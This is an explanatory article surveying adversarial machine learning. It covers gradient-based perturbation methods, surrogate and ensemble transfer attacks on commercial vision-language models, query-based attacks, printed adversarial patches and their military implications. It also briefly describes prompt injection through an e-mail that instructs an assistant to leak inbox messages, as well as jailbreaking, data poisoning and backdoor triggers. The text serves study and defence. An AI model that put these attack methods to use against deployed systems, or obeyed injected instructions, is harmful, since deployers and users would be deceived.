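# Attacking an opponent's AI with adversarial inputs: methods, spillover and policy

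## What does it mean to attack an opponent's AI with crafted inputs?

Many systems that sort e-mail, check faces, steer cars and pick out vehicles in drone footage use machine learning. They learn from examples, whereas older programs followed rules written by a programmer. An adversary can make such a system fail by breaking into or destroying the computer that runs it. The adversary can also leave the computer alone and craft an input that makes the system err, such as a road sign with a few stickers on it or a sentence hidden in a document. Adversarial machine learning is the study of this kind of manipulation and the defences against it.

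*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates early demonstrations of attacks on spam filters to 2004 and the discovery of an effective method against neural networks to 2013. It counts more than 11,000 papers on the subject on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. In this field, the target system is the learned system that the attacker wants to make fail, and the deployer is the party that uses it.

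### Parameters, scores and thresholds

A learned model is, in effect, a long formula. It takes an input as a list of numbers (for a photograph, the brightness and colour of each pixel), combines them with its parameters, which are numbers stored in the model, and produces a score for each possible answer. According to *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a Georgetown University primer for policymakers, a model can have anywhere from a few to hundreds of billions of parameters. Nobody sets the parameters of a large model by hand. During training, a program repeatedly runs the model on examples, compares its answers with the right ones, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, until they fit the patterns in the data.

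Lohn gave a common image-recognition model a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown. The model returned "castle" with a score of 85.8 percent, "palace" with 3.17 and "monastery" with 2.4. "Castle" was a decent guess, because the model's developers had not equipped it to recognise universities.

A deployer needs a rule to turn a model's score into a decision. For example, a mail service might block every message that scores above 90 percent for spam. Lowering this cut-off, called the decision threshold, lets less spam through (fewer false negatives) but blocks more genuine messages (more false positives). Some deployers send doubtful cases to people. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that works this way. Among 4,600 inputs that its model had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that somebody had crafted to get past it. The attackers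 had used simple methods, such as cropping, masking or blurring an image. They only had to move the model's score across the threshold.

### Why a model that is accurate on average still fails

Developers measure a model's accuracy on examples they held back from training. A score of 99 percent is an average over ordinary inputs of the kind they collected. An attacker searches for the inputs on which the model fails and sends those.

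Comiter's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses a stop sign to explain why attackers can always find such inputs. A model may train on thousands of images of stop signs, in sun and shade and from many angles, and learn patterns of colour and shape that reliably go with the label, but it does not learn the concept of a stop sign, or even of a sign. The training data is finite and there are endless ways to put tape on a sign, so the data will always miss some variations. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on image features that do not match anything a person would look at. If those features really help to predict the label, the weakness and the accuracy have the same source, and more ordinary training data will not remove the weakness.

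Lohn then attacked the model that had labeled Healy Hall a castle. Using published techniques, his program made a series of small changes to the pixels of the photograph. The two pictures look identical to the human eye, but the model gave "triceratops" a score of 99.9 percent for the altered one. An input built to make a model err is called an adversarial example. The change that produces it is a perturbation, which an attacker can compute from the model's parameters. The program took fewer than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. The attack was easy because Lohn had an exact copy of the model and a photograph has many pixels to adjust. An attacker has much less room to make changes when a model takes only a few inputs.

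Comiter compares these attacks to the inflatable tanks that the Allies set up opposite Calais in 1944, which German photographic analysts took for a real army. Both exploit pattern-matching, but an inflatable tank has to look like a tank to fool a person, while the altered photograph of Healy Hall looks nothing like a dinosaur.

Adversarial inputs seldom occur by accident in everyday life. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay on threats to NATO missions (not the NIST taxonomy of the same title), argues that this should not reassure armed forces. They most want to send machines into enemy-held territory because it is the most dangerous for soldiers, but the enemy also has the most control there over what the sensors encounter. Peacetime accuracy tests are therefore least useful for predicting performance in those places.

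Comiter wrote in 2019 that nobody could currently fix these weaknesses. The NIST account is only slightly less bleak. Three families of defence have withstood attack so far, including adversarial training, in which the developer adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. All three reduce accuracy or require a great deal of computing. Many other defences failed under serious attack, and one team bypassed 13 published ones.

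### Four routes

An attacker can exploit what a model has learned, or what it is about to learn, by four routes.

- With crafted inputs at the time of use, the attacker alters what a finished model receives, as a spammer does by writing a digit in place of a letter so that the filter no longer matches the word.
- An adversarial policy is a way of playing or acting that someone has trained to make one particular opponent fail, much as a chess player might discover that a certain program always grabs a bait pawn, and then beat it every time with an opening that any club player would punish.
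- In prompt injection, the attacker places text where a language model will read it, so that the model treats the text as an instruction: an e-mail might carry a line telling the recipient's AI assistant to add the last three messages in the inbox to its summary.
- Data poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns, as when a malware author first releases harmless programs that resemble the malware, and an antivirus product learns to class that kind of code as safe.

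The harmless look-alike is Lohn's example. Schröer, Pajola and colleagues (2025) give the e-mail example in *Exploiting AI for Attacks* and point out that prompt injection does not work on older kinds of model. An image classifier cannot follow instructions, but a language model can, and Vassilev and colleagues attribute the problem to instructions and data reaching it through the same channel. Schröer and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a prompt gets a model to break its explicit safety rules, whereas an injected instruction need not break any rule.

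An adversarial policy wins with legal moves that steer the game into positions the opponent handles badly. These moves play the same role as altered pixels in an image. Adversarial policies are easy to confuse with a related weakness, the failure of AI when the rules change. Alhajjar cites game-playing programs that beat any human but collapse when somebody slightly alters the rules.

Poisoning acts through training and the other routes act on a finished model, but a backdoor attack combines the two. The attacker uses the training data to teach the model a particular response to a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an image, and later shows it the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature requires control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

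### Hacking, jamming and bombing

Hacking in the usual sense exploits a mistake in the code or a careless user, and the owner can correct the mistake after finding it. Adversarial examples will fool even a model with flawless code, clean training data and a well-guarded server. Lohn compares fixing this weakness to fixing a hardware flaw, which is notoriously hard, rather than patching ordinary software. The attacker also doesn't have to break into the target system. In Lohn's example, an adversary might never touch a spy drone, but instead break into the company that designed it, take the model, and use the copy to work out what will mislead the original. Hacking and crafted inputs often go together like this. An intruder who alters a training database is carrying out a hack and a poisoning attack at once.

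Comiter calls attacks on enemy AI "a modern-day version of radar jamming", and both do deny the opponent the use of a sensor. Jamming floods a receiver with interference. The receiver has no learned model behind it, and the operator will often notice that the picture has broken up, whereas a classifier given an adversarial example keeps returning confident answers.

Bombing a data centre or cutting a cable takes away an AI's computing power or connection, regardless of what the model has learned. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* lists networks, data centres and undersea cables, along with the data itself, among the things adversaries will attack as armies come to rely on AI.

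Specialists disagree about whether these attacks exploit a new kind of vulnerability. Comiter holds that attacks on AI differ fundamentally from ordinary cyberattacks. The Atlantic Council, in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, concludes that military AI changes the consequences of interference but brings no new kinds of vulnerability. They disagree largely because the Council considers a wider range of attacks. It includes cyber, physical and electromagnetic attacks on data, algorithms and computing power, and much of that would apply to any computer system. Prompt injection also partly supports the Council's view, since Vassilev and colleagues compare it to a decades-old flaw in databases, where a program mistakes typed data for commands. Comiter has the better case on adversarial examples, because there is no faulty line of code to correct.

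### Adversarial AI and offensive AI

Schröer and colleagues found both newspapers and academic papers that mix up the terms "adversarial AI" and "offensive AI". The researchers use "adversarial AI" for attacks that target an AI model. They define "offensive AI" as the deliberate use of an AI model to violate the security or privacy of any target, whether a person, a bank or another model.

Adversarial AI and offensive AI can overlap. In the second half of 2020, the US identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks that state employment agencies were using, as Vassilev and colleagues recount. Some people wore masks, some presented images or videos of other people, and some used deepfakes, which are synthetic images or videos that AI generates. Using a deepfake against a face-recognition model is both adversarial and offensive AI. The masks were only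 adversarial AI, because the attackers used no AI, while a phone call to a company's accountant in a cloned voice is only offensive AI, because the victim is human.

Adversarial AI need not be malicious. Comiter imagines a kidnapper wanted by the police and a Uighur Muslim avoiding the Chinese state's cameras, both wearing the same specially patterned glasses to defeat face recognition.

### What the attacker knows and wants

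Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and, under the strict definition of Vassilev and colleagues, its training data and design as well. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing at all. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between, such as when the attacker knows the design but not the parameters.

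Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, because they assume no inside knowledge and use interfaces open to any customer. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study, reached a more sceptical result for the US Department of Defense. It found that many attacks meant to hide objects from a detection algorithm were infeasible to design and deploy, partly because the attacker would have to know too much. The two findings are compatible because attackers have different access to commercial and military systems. A commercial online service will score any picture a customer uploads, thousands of times if need be, but an enemy cannot query an army's targeting software. The enemy has to steal the model, recover a copy from wrecked equipment, or build a surrogate model and hope that whatever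 fools the surrogate also fools the original.

How much an attacker needs to know about the target model depends on the aim. Some attackers want one specific error, such as a face-recognition system mistaking a particular stranger for a particular employee. For others any error will do, such as a tank's owner who wants it to be classified as a rock or a bird, or not detected at all. Lohn reports that the doctored photograph of Healy Hall had a good chance of fooling other image classifiers too, but that getting them to label it "triceratops" would have been harder without a copy of those models.

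An attacker may also try to undermine the deployer's confidence in the system. Comiter describes a burglar alarm that runs on video. An attacker who makes it report every stray cat and swaying tree as an intruder can cause so many false alarms that the owner switches it off, and then walk in. Vassilev and colleagues add the related aim of slowing a system down or making it unavailable to its users. Doubt can do damage even where no attack has succeeded. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study for the British Foreign Office, concludes that the perception of vulnerability alone undermines the credibility of UK defence with allies and adversaries, and that an ordinary malfunction is hard to tell from a deliberate attack. A deployer may therefore distrust a system that has not been attacked.

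### Testing one's own system and attacking another's

Testers and attackers use the same methods. The NIST glossary defines red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often by adversarial means, and researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system holds up against the worst possible adversary. The word "attack" in this literature therefore covers much harmless laboratory work, whereas in the law of war it means only acts of violence against the adversary.

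Testing an AI system and attacking an opponent's differ in permission, access and what each side does with a failure. A tester works with the owner's consent, usually has the model's parameters, can try as often as the budget allows, and reports any failures so that the owner can retrain the model or add a safeguard. An attacker often has a single chance, can deliver inputs only through channels such as the opponent's cameras or mailboxes, and has a strong reason to keep a working input secret. A successful test therefore shows that a flaw exists, but it is weak evidence that an enemy could find the flaw and get a working input to the system.

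Comiter wants the United States to develop attacks on adversaries' systems and then use them against its own, because otherwise its forces would first face such attacks in a war. Outside researchers fall somewhere between testers and attackers. In 2019 the Chinese company Tencent unveiled three attacks on Tesla cars, one of which made a car veer while driving, and posted a video of them. The video showed both would-be defenders and would-be attackers that the attacks worked.

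## How can an attacker craft inputs for a model it cannot see?

Attackers who cannot see the target model usually craft the input against another model whose parameters they have, then send it to the target. The technique therefore builds on the easier case, in which attackers have a full copy of the model they are attacking.

### With a full copy of the model

Let x be the input, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel, y the correct answer, and θ (theta) the model's parameters. Developers train a model with a cost function, J(θ, x, y), which is larger the worse the model's answer fits y. Training adjusts θ to make J small, while an attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts x to make J large. People would notice a big change to a picture, so the attacker looks for the perturbation η (eta) that makes J(θ, x + η, y) as large as possible while keeping every entry of η between −ε and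 +ε, where ε (epsilon) is a limit the attacker sets.

Szegedy and colleagues, who discovered in 2013 that neural networks have this weakness, solved the problem with a slow general-purpose search. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The term ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the cost with respect to the input. It has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which J rises as that pixel gets brighter. Standard software computes it with the same routine that developers use in training. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1. Since each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others, the attacker does best by changing every pixel by the full ε, however little that pixel matters by itself.

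The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear model, which multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose each input has 1,000 numbers, the average absolute weight is 0.02, and the deployer treats any score above zero as a "yes". One input scores −0.6, a "no". The attacker shifts each of its numbers by 0.05, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, so every shift raises the score. The total increase is 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.02 = 1.0, which takes the score from −0.6 to 0.4 and changes the decision to "yes". Any shift above 0.03 would have been enough.

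Random shifts of 0.05 would mostly cancel out. If all the weights are the same size, random shifts typically move the score by about 0.03 (0.05 × 0.02 × √1,000), a twentieth of what the attacker needs. This is why a classifier can work despite a good deal of ordinary camera noise and still fail on a much fainter pattern.

Goodfellow and colleagues write the change in the score as εmn, where ε is the limit on the change to each input, m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. The small changes to each input add up, so the score can move further when there are more inputs. With 10,000 inputs and the same weights, shifting each input by anything above 0.003 would flip the decision above. A shift of 0.0035, on a scale from 0 to 1, is less than one of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary digital picture.

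A deep network is not linear, so the gradient at x is a reliable guide only close to x. Even so, on handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the full brightness range, Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack caused error rates of 99.9 percent on a simple classifier and 89.4 percent on a deeper network. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the one-step error rate stayed between 63 and 69 percent as the limit ε ranged from 2 to 32 brightness levels. Raising the limit barely helped the attacker, presumably because a single large step goes beyond the region where the gradient is accurate.

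The remedy is to take many short strides and recompute the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here t counts the steps, α (alpha) is the size of one step, and "clip" moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. To get a chosen error, the attacker puts the answer it wants in place of y and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for that answer. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Kurakin and colleagues (2016) with the repeated and targeted versions. Researchers now mostly call the repeated method projected gradient descent and cite Madry and colleagues (2017) for it. Lohn used it to make a model label a photo of Healy Hall as a triceratops. Attacks in 2026 still use it or a close variant, typically for 100 to 300 steps.

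### Surrogates and ensembles

Without θ, an attacker cannot compute the target's gradient, but can use the gradient of a surrogate model to craft an input and hope that it also fools the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that one adversarial example often fools several networks, including networks with a different design or trained on a different part of the data.

An attacker can get a surrogate in several ways. Lohn describes model extraction, in which the attacker records enough of the target's inputs and outputs to train a close copy, and the easier option of guessing which published model the victim started from. The easiest surrogates to obtain are those that anyone can download, and these work surprisingly well against vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text. Such a model contains an image encoder, which turns the picture into a list of numbers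 for the language part to work from. Public encoders such as OpenAI's CLIP do much the same job, so the attacker can run the repeated method on one of them, pushing its output away from that of the original picture or towards that of another picture, without ever running a complete vision-language model. The equipment is modest, and Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran their original experiments for *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* on six consumer graphics cards.

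Surrogates fail when the target relies on different parts of the picture. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, divided pictures into tiles and marked the fifth that mattered most to each model. They measured the overlap between two models as the number of tiles in both sets divided by the number in either, which would be about 0.11 for sets drawn at random. CLIP scored between 0.10 and 0.16 with SigLIP, another public encoder, and 0.11 with LLaVA, an open vision-language model, so the surrogate was hardly better than chance at showing where to put the perturbation. When the researchers instead chose the tiles that best matched a written description of the picture, the overlap with LLaVA was 0.22, and they aimed their perturbations at those tiles.

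An ensemble attack averages the gradients of several surrogates. A perturbation that raises the loss for all of them is more likely to exploit something the target shares. Success depends heavily on which surrogates are used. Zhao and colleagues tried pairs of CLIP encoders that divide the image into tiles of different sizes. A pair with 32-pixel tiles succeeded on 70 percent of images against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and 59 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A pair with 14-pixel tiles succeeded on 6 percent against Claude and 92 percent against Gemini. A mixture of four encoders with three tile sizes reached 67 percent against Claude and 97 percent against Gemini.

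The team chose that mixture by comparing candidates' scores on commercial models. The finished attack sends no queries while it builds an image, but its design relied on earlier access to real targets. The mixture also worked on models released later. Still, an attacker whose target resembles nothing it can test on would have to choose the ensemble without test results to guide it.

Zhao and colleagues also found why M-Attack, the strongest earlier method, was inefficient. At every step, M-Attack compares a random crop of the altered picture with a random crop of the target picture. The gradients from one crop to the next were almost unrelated, even when the crops shared most of their pixels, because a small shift changes what falls into each tile. Each gradient can be written as g = μ + ξ, where μ is the part common to all crops and ξ is the part specific to one crop. Averaging over K crops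 preserves μ and, if the ξ terms are mostly unrelated, cuts their variance to roughly 1/K. With ten crops per step, a better set of encoders and some smaller changes, the success rate rose from 40 to 60 percent on OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra and from 85 to 97 percent on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. An older method that uses a single encoder succeeded 0 to 3 percent of the time on the models in that comparison.

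### Querying the target

An attacker who can send inputs to the target and read the replies does not need a surrogate. If the replies include scores, the attacker can measure the gradient one entry at a time by nudging each number in the input and noting the change in the score. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so one gradient would take about that many queries, and the repeated method needs a new gradient at each step. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues reduced the number of queries by nudging all the pixels at once in random patterns and combining the patterns according to how much each one helped. If the target returns only a label, the attacker can start with an image that the model already gets wrong and move it gradually towards the original, keeping only the moves that preserve the error.

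These attacks require no knowledge of the target's design, but the attacker must send it a long run of nearly identical queries. The queries cost money, and any operator who looks for them can easily spot them. An attacker cannot send queries to a closed military system at all.

Commercial vision-language models return only prose, without scores or fixed labels. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes an attack that uses this prose to decide where to perturb an image. The attack covers 40 small patches of the image with grey, one at a time, and sends the model three requests for each. One asks for a plain description, and the other two mention the scene the attacker wants the model to report. With one description of the untouched image, this takes 121 queries per image. The patches whose removal changes the replies most get the largest share of the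 perturbation. The gradients still come from an ensemble of public encoders.

The researchers ran the attack twice, asking the target which image patches mattered in one run and asking an open model, Qwen3-VL, in the other. The second run sent the target no queries. Querying the target raised success from 93 to 97 percent on GPT-5, from 81 to 85 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 64 to 70 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With 100 images per model, the confidence intervals of each pair overlap heavily, so the benefit could be close to zero. Removing the patch guidance entirely had a much larger effect, cutting success on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70 percent to 19. An older method that uses the target's replies to refine the image reached 3 percent on GPT-5, 2 on Gemini and 0 on Claude in the same tests.

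### One perturbation for many inputs

All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. Sometimes the attacker cannot do that, for example because it does not control the camera and so will not know the exact frame in advance. It then wants a universal perturbation, a single change that causes errors on most inputs.

If a model is linear, an attacker can use the same pattern against every image of a class. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6 percent. The signs of the model's gradient depend only on the weights and the label, so they are the same for every 3 and reversed for every 7. The attacker therefore needs only one pattern and its negative. Adding these to the digits raised the error rate to 99 percent. A person would not guess from the pattern that the task involved 3s and 7s.

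In a deep network the gradient changes with the picture. Goodfellow and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a perturbation's direction matters more than its exact starting point, and that this is why perturbations carry over between clean inputs. To build a universal perturbation, the attacker runs the repeated method over a collection of images, adding up their gradients while keeping one shared change. This requires a surrogate or the target's parameters, and a sample of the kind of picture the target will receive. Because the shared change is a compromise between all those pictures, it will usually be weaker than a perturbation made for a single picture at the same limit. The crop experiments of Zhao and colleagues suggest a further difficulty with encoders that process images in tiles, since a pattern that lands a few pixels from its intended position may line up badly with the gradient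 there. Printed and painted patterns face this problem among many others, because the attacker can't control exactly where they land.

### Any error and a chosen error

An attacker who will accept any error only has to move the input out of the region that the target model gets right, and many directions lead out of it. To cause a specific error, the attacker has to move the input into one particular region, which may lie in a different direction for the target than for the surrogate.

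The figures below are for images that researchers built using public models, without querying the target, and then submitted to commercial models. Unlike the others, *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested an attack that altered both a picture and its caption, and counted it as a success when the model misjudged whether the two matched.

| Source | What the attacker wanted | Success rate by target |
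|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Bai and colleagues | Any wrong description | GPT-4o 80%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 67%, GPT-5.4 82% |
| *On Success and Simplicity* | A wrong verdict on a matching pair | GPT-4.1 Mini 72%, GPT-5 Mini 50% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | A description of a chosen scene | GPT-5 93%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 81%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 64% |
| Zhao and colleagues | A description of a chosen scene | GPT-6 Astra 60%, GPT-6.1 Sol 61%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 97% |

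Chosen errors seem harder to produce than other errors, although they do not look harder in the table. The attacks in the last two rows could change each pixel by up to 16 of its 255 steps, while Zhang, Bai and colleagues allowed 8 on average. A fairer comparison uses one family of attack, which Dong and colleagues developed in 2023 against Google's chatbot Bard. Versions of it produced some error on 37 to 53 percent of images in the tests of Zhang, Bai and colleagues, but a chosen error on only 4 to 17 percent across the six models in the last two rows, even with the larger allowance. This is rough evidence because the targets were different, but the gap is large.

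How much each pixel may change also affects how often an attacker can cause a chosen error. With a limit of 4 steps per pixel, no attack that Zhao and colleagues tested succeeded more than 20 percent of the time on the GPT-6 models. With a limit of 8, their own attack succeeded 44 to 51 percent of the time. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a success rate of at most 5 percent at 8 steps and 70 percent at 16.

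An attack's measured success also depends on how closely the target's description must match the scene the attacker had in mind. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had a language model rate the similarity between the target's description of the altered picture and its description of the chosen scene on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted scores of 0.3 or higher as successes. Raising the threshold to 0.8 cut the query-assisted attack's success rate from 97 to 28 percent on GPT-5 and from 70 to 7 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three people who judged 300 of the replies without seeing the ratings agreed with the verdicts at the 0.3 threshold 93.7 percent of the time, which gives the lower threshold some support. The gist of the chosen scene usually transfers, but the details mostly do not. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the replies contained every keyword of the chosen scene in 20 percent of cases on GPT-6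 Astra and 48 percent on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The gist is enough for an attacker who wants the model to report "some rusty metal", but not for one who needs it to report a particular serial number on the metal.

All these percentages are less reliable than they look. Zhao and colleagues give 60, 68 and 69 percent for GPT-6 Astra in different tables, for what appears to be the same configuration, and between 58 and 76 percent for the smaller GPT-6 Luna. Most of the tests use 100 pairs of images.

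Newer models are not reliably harder to fool. M-Attack succeeded on 96 percent of images against GPT-5 and 40 percent against GPT-6 Astra, but its success rate against Claude rose from 9 percent on Sonnet 4.6 to 85 percent on Sonnet 5.5. Two different teams produced these figures using different models as judges, which may explain some of the swing. Reasoning at length before answering doesn't help much either. Zhao and colleagues made OpenAI's reasoning model o3 give an error they had chosen on 98 percent of images. In some cases, o3's output mentioned suspicious marks in the picture but still described the attacker's scene.

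### Why crafted inputs transfer

It is odd that these attacks work on a model the attacker cannot see. If adversarial examples came from the quirks of one network, they should fail on another, which would have different quirks.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute transfer to the near-linearity of neural networks. If a network behaves almost like a linear model, any perturbation that points roughly along its gradient will fool it once the perturbation is large enough. Adversarial inputs therefore fill broad regions rather than isolated points, and the regions of two models are likely to overlap. The researchers also suggest that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, which would explain why they often agree on the wrong answer. To test this, they built adversarial digits on a deep network and tried them on two simpler models, one linear and one strongly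 non-linear. When the deep network and the linear model both misread a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 percent of the time. The deep network and the non-linear model did so 54.3 percent of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their hypothesis does not explain all the errors that transfer.

The near-linearity account was generally accepted by 2016, according to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), but later evidence has challenged it. Many neural networks are made of many linear pieces joined at kinks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to find every kink along a straight line through the space of inputs. The gradient-sign direction crossed more kinks than a random direction, and the original and altered inputs sat on different linear pieces. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption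 behind the linear explanation. That seems right for the strict version, in which the network is exactly linear between the two inputs. A looser version could survive, because a path with many kinks can still be fairly straight if each kink is slight, and counting kinks does not measure how sharp they are.

According to a competing explanation, which *Ignition Phase* (2025) credits to Ilyas and colleagues, models learn features that help them predict the label but mean nothing to a person. Two models trained on similar images will learn many of the same features, so a perturbation that imitates a shared feature will fool both.

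If transfer depends on features that models share, a surrogate should work best when it relies on the same features as the target. Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore fragile patterns. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), surrogates trained this way relied more on whole objects and less on local texture, and the examples built on them transferred to a wide range of targets. The paper's explanation is that all models need the features of whole objects. *RobustBlack* (2024) appears to find the opposite, that robust surrogates do worse than ordinary ones against ordinary targets, but it studied extremely robust models, which it contrasts with the mildly robust ones in earlier work. A little adversarial training may remove features that only the surrogate uses, while a lot may remove fragile features that ordinary targets still use. Neither paper shows this. Both findings fit the idea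 that transfer depends on shared features, but they disagree about which features those are.

The simplest explanation for why adversarial inputs transfer between models is that the models have similar data and designs. *Defense That Attacks* notes that these inputs transfer well between closely related architectures even without any hardening. An attack by Zhang, Bai and colleagues, built on a CLIP encoder, caused errors on 55 percent of images in LLaVA, which also uses CLIP, and on 39 and 41 percent in two open models that use other encoders. The training data need not be identical, since Szegedy and colleagues saw transfer between networks trained on different subsets. But attackers do seem to need data of the same general kind. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) lists the attack of Papernot and colleagues (2017) among those that depend strongly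 on data from the target's domain.

These accounts are largely compatible, since models share features partly because they share data. Under any of them, transfer from public encoders to commercial vision-language models is close to the best case for an attacker, because both are trained on enormous collections of ordinary pictures and captions. A system that an army has trained on its own infrared footage has less in common with anything an outsider can download, so the success rates in the table are probably a poor guide to attacks on it.

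None of the accounts lets anyone predict whether a particular input will transfer. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* reports that Katzir and Elovici (2021) found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a given adversarial example will fool a given unseen model, and concluded that the practical threat from transfer is frequently overstated. That conclusion applies more to an attacker with a single attempt, who cannot tell beforehand whether the picture will work, than to one who can upload a hundred pictures to a commercial service and tolerate forty failures.

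## Do crafted patterns fool real sensors in the field?

An attacker who uploads a doctored photograph to a chatbot controls every pixel the model receives. An attacker who wants to fool the camera on a drone or a car controls none of them. It can only change things in the scene, for example by painting a roof or putting stickers on a sign, and the camera then turns the scene into pixels. (A sign can also carry a written command for a model that reads text, which is a different kind of attack.)

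Attackers in the field cannot spread a faint change over the whole picture, because they cannot alter parts of the scene such as the sky. Instead they use an adversarial patch, a limited area whose colours they can change as much as they like. Zhang and colleagues, in the RAND study of military feasibility, trace the idea to Brown and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that a large enough sticker with a colourful pattern can fool an image classifier, both as a digital overlay and as a real object. Such patches often look garish, which matters little if no person is watching.

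### What the camera does to a pattern

Printers cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show. To measure how much this limits an attacker, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, then let their program use only the colours that the printer had reproduced. They tested the patches in simulated aerial images. Against three of six models that label every pixel of a picture, the patch in real printer colours did better than one in an evenly spaced set of colours, though it did worse against some other models. The team tested two explanations, but the results supported neither. Other constraints did more harm. When a 1.2-metre patch also had to have coarse detail and resemble an ordinary design, its success rate fell from 4.2 percent to 0.1 percent.

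Distance does more damage than ink. Suppose a patch has R painted cells along each side, each side is s metres long, and one pixel of the image covers g metres of ground. The number of cells that fall within the width of one pixel is:

ρ = Rg/s

Shrestha and colleagues used a pattern of 256 by 256 cells, 2 metres on a side, at 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel. This gives ρ = 256 × 0.056 / 2 ≈ 7.2, so the camera blends about seven cells in each direction into one pixel, and the pattern reaches the model as roughly 36 by 36 pixels. At twice the height, the same camera would record it as about 18 by 18. The attacker therefore has to rely on coarse blotches, and the model receives fewer of them as the camera climbs.

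In the simulations, with the camera almost directly overhead, the patch in printer colours defeated one model in 69 percent of views from 19 to 30 metres and 4 percent from 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, success also fell as the camera tilted, from 29 percent within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Light mattered less, with success rates of 17 percent in the morning and 11 percent in the evening.

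Printed and painted patterns mainly fool cameras that record visible light. A thermal camera detects an engine's heat whatever colour the bonnet is, and radar detects reflections from metal.

### Optimising over many views

An attacker can prepare for some of this variation. The standard method is expectation over transformation, which Anish Athalye and three colleagues at MIT introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Instead of raising the model's cost J on one picture, the attacker raises its average over many simulated views:

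δ* = argmax E[J(θ, t(δ), y)], with t drawn at random from T

Here δ is the pattern, t is one simulated view, which turns the pattern into a picture a camera might take, and T is the range of views the attacker expects. E is the average, and θ and y are, as before, the model's parameters and the correct answer. The program takes many small steps, as in the repeated method, but draws a new batch of random views for each one. For a flat decal, the views might differ in angle, size and brightness. For a solid object, Athalye and colleagues wrapped the pattern around a 3D model and treated the rendering as part of the view.

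A patch designed to work on many vehicles and from many views is weaker than one designed for a single image. Shrestha and colleagues took 24 overhead images of vehicles and built a separate patch for each, with no limits on colour. All 24 patches defeated the model, which missed 47 percent of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch as well as many underneath it. A single patch optimised for all vehicles and views defeated the model in 58 percent of the same images and made it miss only 6.5 percent of the vehicle pixels outside the patch. When that patch also had to meet printing constraints, the figures fell to 42 percent and 3 percent. The printable patch therefore did little more than cover part of the roof. Pictures in which a patch makes a whole vehicle vanish may show patches made for one known image, which is an easier task.

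Simulation also helps only with conditions the attacker thinks to simulate, and simulating more is not always better. In Woo and Lee (2026), *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, a roof patch optimised under simulated snow, rain and fog cut a detector's confidence by 54 percent in ordinary test images, while one optimised without weather cut it by 73 percent. Woo and Lee conclude that weather did not help, but the weather patch was slightly more effective by their other measure, the detector's overall accuracy, so the conclusion depends on which measure is used.

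### Signs, spectacles and a turtle

The early physical experiments mostly tested whether such attacks could work. As Shrestha and colleagues recount, Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition with printed spectacle frames, and Eykholt and colleagues put printed perturbations on road signs and tested them from different distances and angles. Thys and colleagues printed a patch that defeated a person detector at ground level. Later teams printed patterns on clothing, and these patterns also had to work when the fabric creased.

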